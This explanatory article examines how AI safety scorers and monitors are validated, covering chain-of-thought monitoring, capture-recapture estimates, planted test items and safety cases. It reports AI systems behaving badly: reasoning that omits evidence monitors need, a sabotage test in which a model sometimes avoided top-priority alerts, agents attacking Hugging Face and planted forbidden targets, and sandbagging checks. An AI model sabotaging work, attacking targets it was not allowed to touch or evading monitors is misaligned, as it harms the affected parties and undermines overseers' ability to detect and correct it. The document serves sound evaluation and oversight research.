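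However, the monitor judged the models by their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works. In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was often shorter and left out evidence that a monitor needs. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious violations but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have committed the same number. False alarms also matter because serious flags are so rare. One false alarm in every 3,000 tasks would account for about 18 of Astra's 34 flags.

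Other results suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. In simulated workplace applications, 3.4% of Astra's tasks ended in outcomes such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure what the models did, so the results depend less on how openly the models reasoned.

Training can make this kind of monitor less reliable if a grader rewards reassuring reasoning. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown the chain of thought to some graders used in training recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside researcher mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels might never expose such a mistake, since the verdicts could all be correct, so someone has to check which text the grader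 receives. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on the chain of thought.

### A second scorer

A second scorer can reveal errors when it disagrees with the first, but people still have to find out which one is wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor read Astra's reasoning to detect whether the model had acted without a required confirmation, and a separate grader supplied the reference answers. Researchers read the cases the monitor had apparently missed and found that most were due to flaws in the test. Sometimes the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see, and sometimes the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operations needed approval. Without that review, these cases would have counted as monitor failures in the sensitivity figure.

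Comparing two scorers can also give a rough estimate of how many harmful responses both missed. Biologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose people have checked every flag and confirmed that scorer A found 80 harmful responses and scorer B found 70, including 56 that A also found. B therefore found 56 of A's 80, or 70%. If B also finds 70% of all harmful responses, there are 70 / 0.7 = 100 in total. Together the scorers found 94, so both missed about six.

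The estimate is too low if the scorers tend to miss the same responses. Suppose there are still 100 harmful responses, but 65 of them are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 86. The scorers have found 85 different ones, so only one appears to be left, when there are really 15. Scorers built from the same labels are especially likely to miss the same responses, so the second one should come from different data, and preferably from different raters. Even then, two teams may have overlooked the same kind of harm.

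OpenAI applies a similar idea to its safeguards. It trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that block such content, to "decorrelate" the two. This can keep a single weakness from defeating both layers, but OpenAI describes separate training as a way to build safeguards, and the method doesn't validate the graders that produce the published rates.

#### Outside tests of the same model

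Outside testers can use their own prompts as well as their own scorer. SecureBio tested Astra with BioTIER, a set of biology requests marked for the model to either refuse or answer. According to OpenAI, a configuration of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. In OpenAI's test without the blocking system, Astra scored 0.998 for safety on severe biology requests and 0.970 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

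The two tests used different requests and measured different things, so these results don't show that OpenAI's grader missed harm. BioTIER counts a response as a refusal if the system blocks it or if a jury of models classifies it as not substantively answering the request. A response can answer a request and still be safe under OpenAI's policies, and SecureBio noted in an earlier assessment that answers counted as non-refusals vary considerably in risk. Finding out whether the two scorers disagree would require running both on the same responses and having experts label those on which they differ.

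### Test items with known answers

Developers can also check a scorer by mixing responses with known labels into the ordinary ones it scores. Suppose that each month a developer adds 200 responses that experts agree are harmful. If a judge flags 188 one month and 170 the next, after an update to its instructions, the update has probably made it worse. The same method works for human raters, who may become tired or careless. The method reveals such changes quickly and needs no new human labels, but it can't detect failures on kinds of harm missing from the added responses.

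OpenAI tests the system that blocks dangerous biology and cybersecurity content on examples with known answers, which may or may not be mixed with ordinary ones. Experts and employees validated the examples, which include borderline cases from real use, conversations from OpenAI's investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hasn't appeared in use. In the system, a fast classifier picks out conversations on the relevant topics, then a slower model decides whether to block the response. OpenAI measures the performance of the two stages together, which matters because if each stage catches 90% of the harmful content that reaches it, the whole system catches only 81%.

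When a kind of harm has never occurred, synthetic examples may be the only way to check a scorer. The highest severity level in OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents applies to actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor has assigned that level only by mistake or in synthetic tests. Those tests show that it can recognise some such actions, but real cases might look different.

The planted items can resemble real cases more closely if the policy itself produces them. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out a hidden sabotage task alongside ordinary coding work, then removed that instruction from the record before a monitor read it. A program checked whether the sabotage had succeeded, so the test didn't rely on a judge for the correct answer. A specialised monitor with access to the full record caught almost all of the successful sabotage. But under the system used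 in practice, Astra sometimes avoided the highest priority rating, which alerts the security team. A model that sabotages work when instructed may still behave differently from one that does so unprompted.

The number of test cases matters too. In its tests of monitors, OpenAI leaves out some results based on fewer than three cases of the behaviour the monitor should detect. A monitor that caught all three cases could still have a true sensitivity as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

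#### Where the known answers come from

Known answers are useful only if they come from something more reliable than the scorer. OpenAI retired a biology test in which models designed DNA sequences to bind to particular proteins, because another neural network, BPNet, scored the designs. A higher score might have meant that a model had learned more biology, or only that it was reproducing BPNet's mistakes. OpenAI decided to focus more on tests based on laboratory measurements. The same problem would arise if a developer used one judge's verdicts to check another judge.

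A program can sometimes give a more reliable answer. In ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, a model succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden piece of text from a target computer and a judge confirms that it used the intended weakness. Software checks can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, another security test, could not reliably identify which flaw had caused a program to fail. OpenAI added an agent to examine the cause and reported the improvement to the test's maintainer.

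### Reports from deployment

Reports from users, employees and victims can reveal harm that no test was designed to detect. In a July 2026 post about models that work on tasks for long periods, OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a new model after incidents that its earlier tests had missed. It turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is evidence that the tests measured something relevant, though OpenAI changed other safeguards at the same time.

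A test built from an incident can also show whether a fix extends beyond the original case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an ExploitGym evaluation. OpenAI later planted tempting but forbidden targets near some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never attacked them. OpenAI didn't train Astra on copies of this test, but it cautions that a rate of zero on two kinds of planted target is weak evidence about other tasks.

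Developers can't measure a scorer's sensitivity from incident reports. If the scorer blocks everything it flags, users see only the harmful responses it missed. Fifty confirmed reports would then be fifty misses, whether the scorer had caught ten harmful responses or ten thousand. If the scorer records flags without blocking responses, the developer can count how many of the reported responses it had flagged, but people don't report harm at random. A user who received bad medical advice may complain, but one who wanted help with a fraud won't, and the fraud's victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

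A lack of reports of harm is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially soon after release. A developer can search its records for responses similar to a reported one, which may show that an apparently isolated mistake is common. This doesn't help if nobody has noticed the harm or if the developer keeps no records.

Following up only on a scorer's flags has a similar weakness, because it can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on its tests, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts. A researcher then followed up by hand on those with suspicious scores, according to a passage from Anthropic's card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

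### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the practice comes from safety-critical industries and that the debate about applying it to frontier AI is still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It aims instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

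In a safety case, a scorer's accuracy can be a separate claim with its own evidence. Suppose a developer wants to show that at most 1% of a policy's responses to dangerous requests are harmful, and the scorer flags 0.4% of them. Leaving sampling error aside, the conclusion holds if the scorer's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flags, is at least 40%, since 0.4% divided by 40% is 1%. The developer could state this threshold and give evidence that sensitivity exceeds it: human labels for a random sample of this policy's responses, results on planted items, and a second scorer's findings. Reviewers could concentrate on whether sensitivity might be below 40%, and the developer could commit to reopening the case if deployment reports suggested that it was.

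The chances of error in the separate claims of a safety case can add up, and there may be no sound way to calculate a probability for claims such as "users will not find a new kind of jailbreak". A developer can state such an assumption openly in the safety case, but it may still be false. A developer that writes its own case also has an incentive to choose favourable evidence, so the case is more convincing if outside reviewers can examine the labels and the scorer.

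OpenAI relied on a document with a similar purpose, an internal safeguards report, when it decided to release Astra. The company's Safety Advisory Group and leadership drew on the report in judging the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a summary in the system card but withholds details that could help attackers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since examples of harmful responses that a classifier misses would show people how to evade it. But a developer could publish the number of human labels, how it selected the labeled responses, and the scorer's overall miss rate without revealing such examples.
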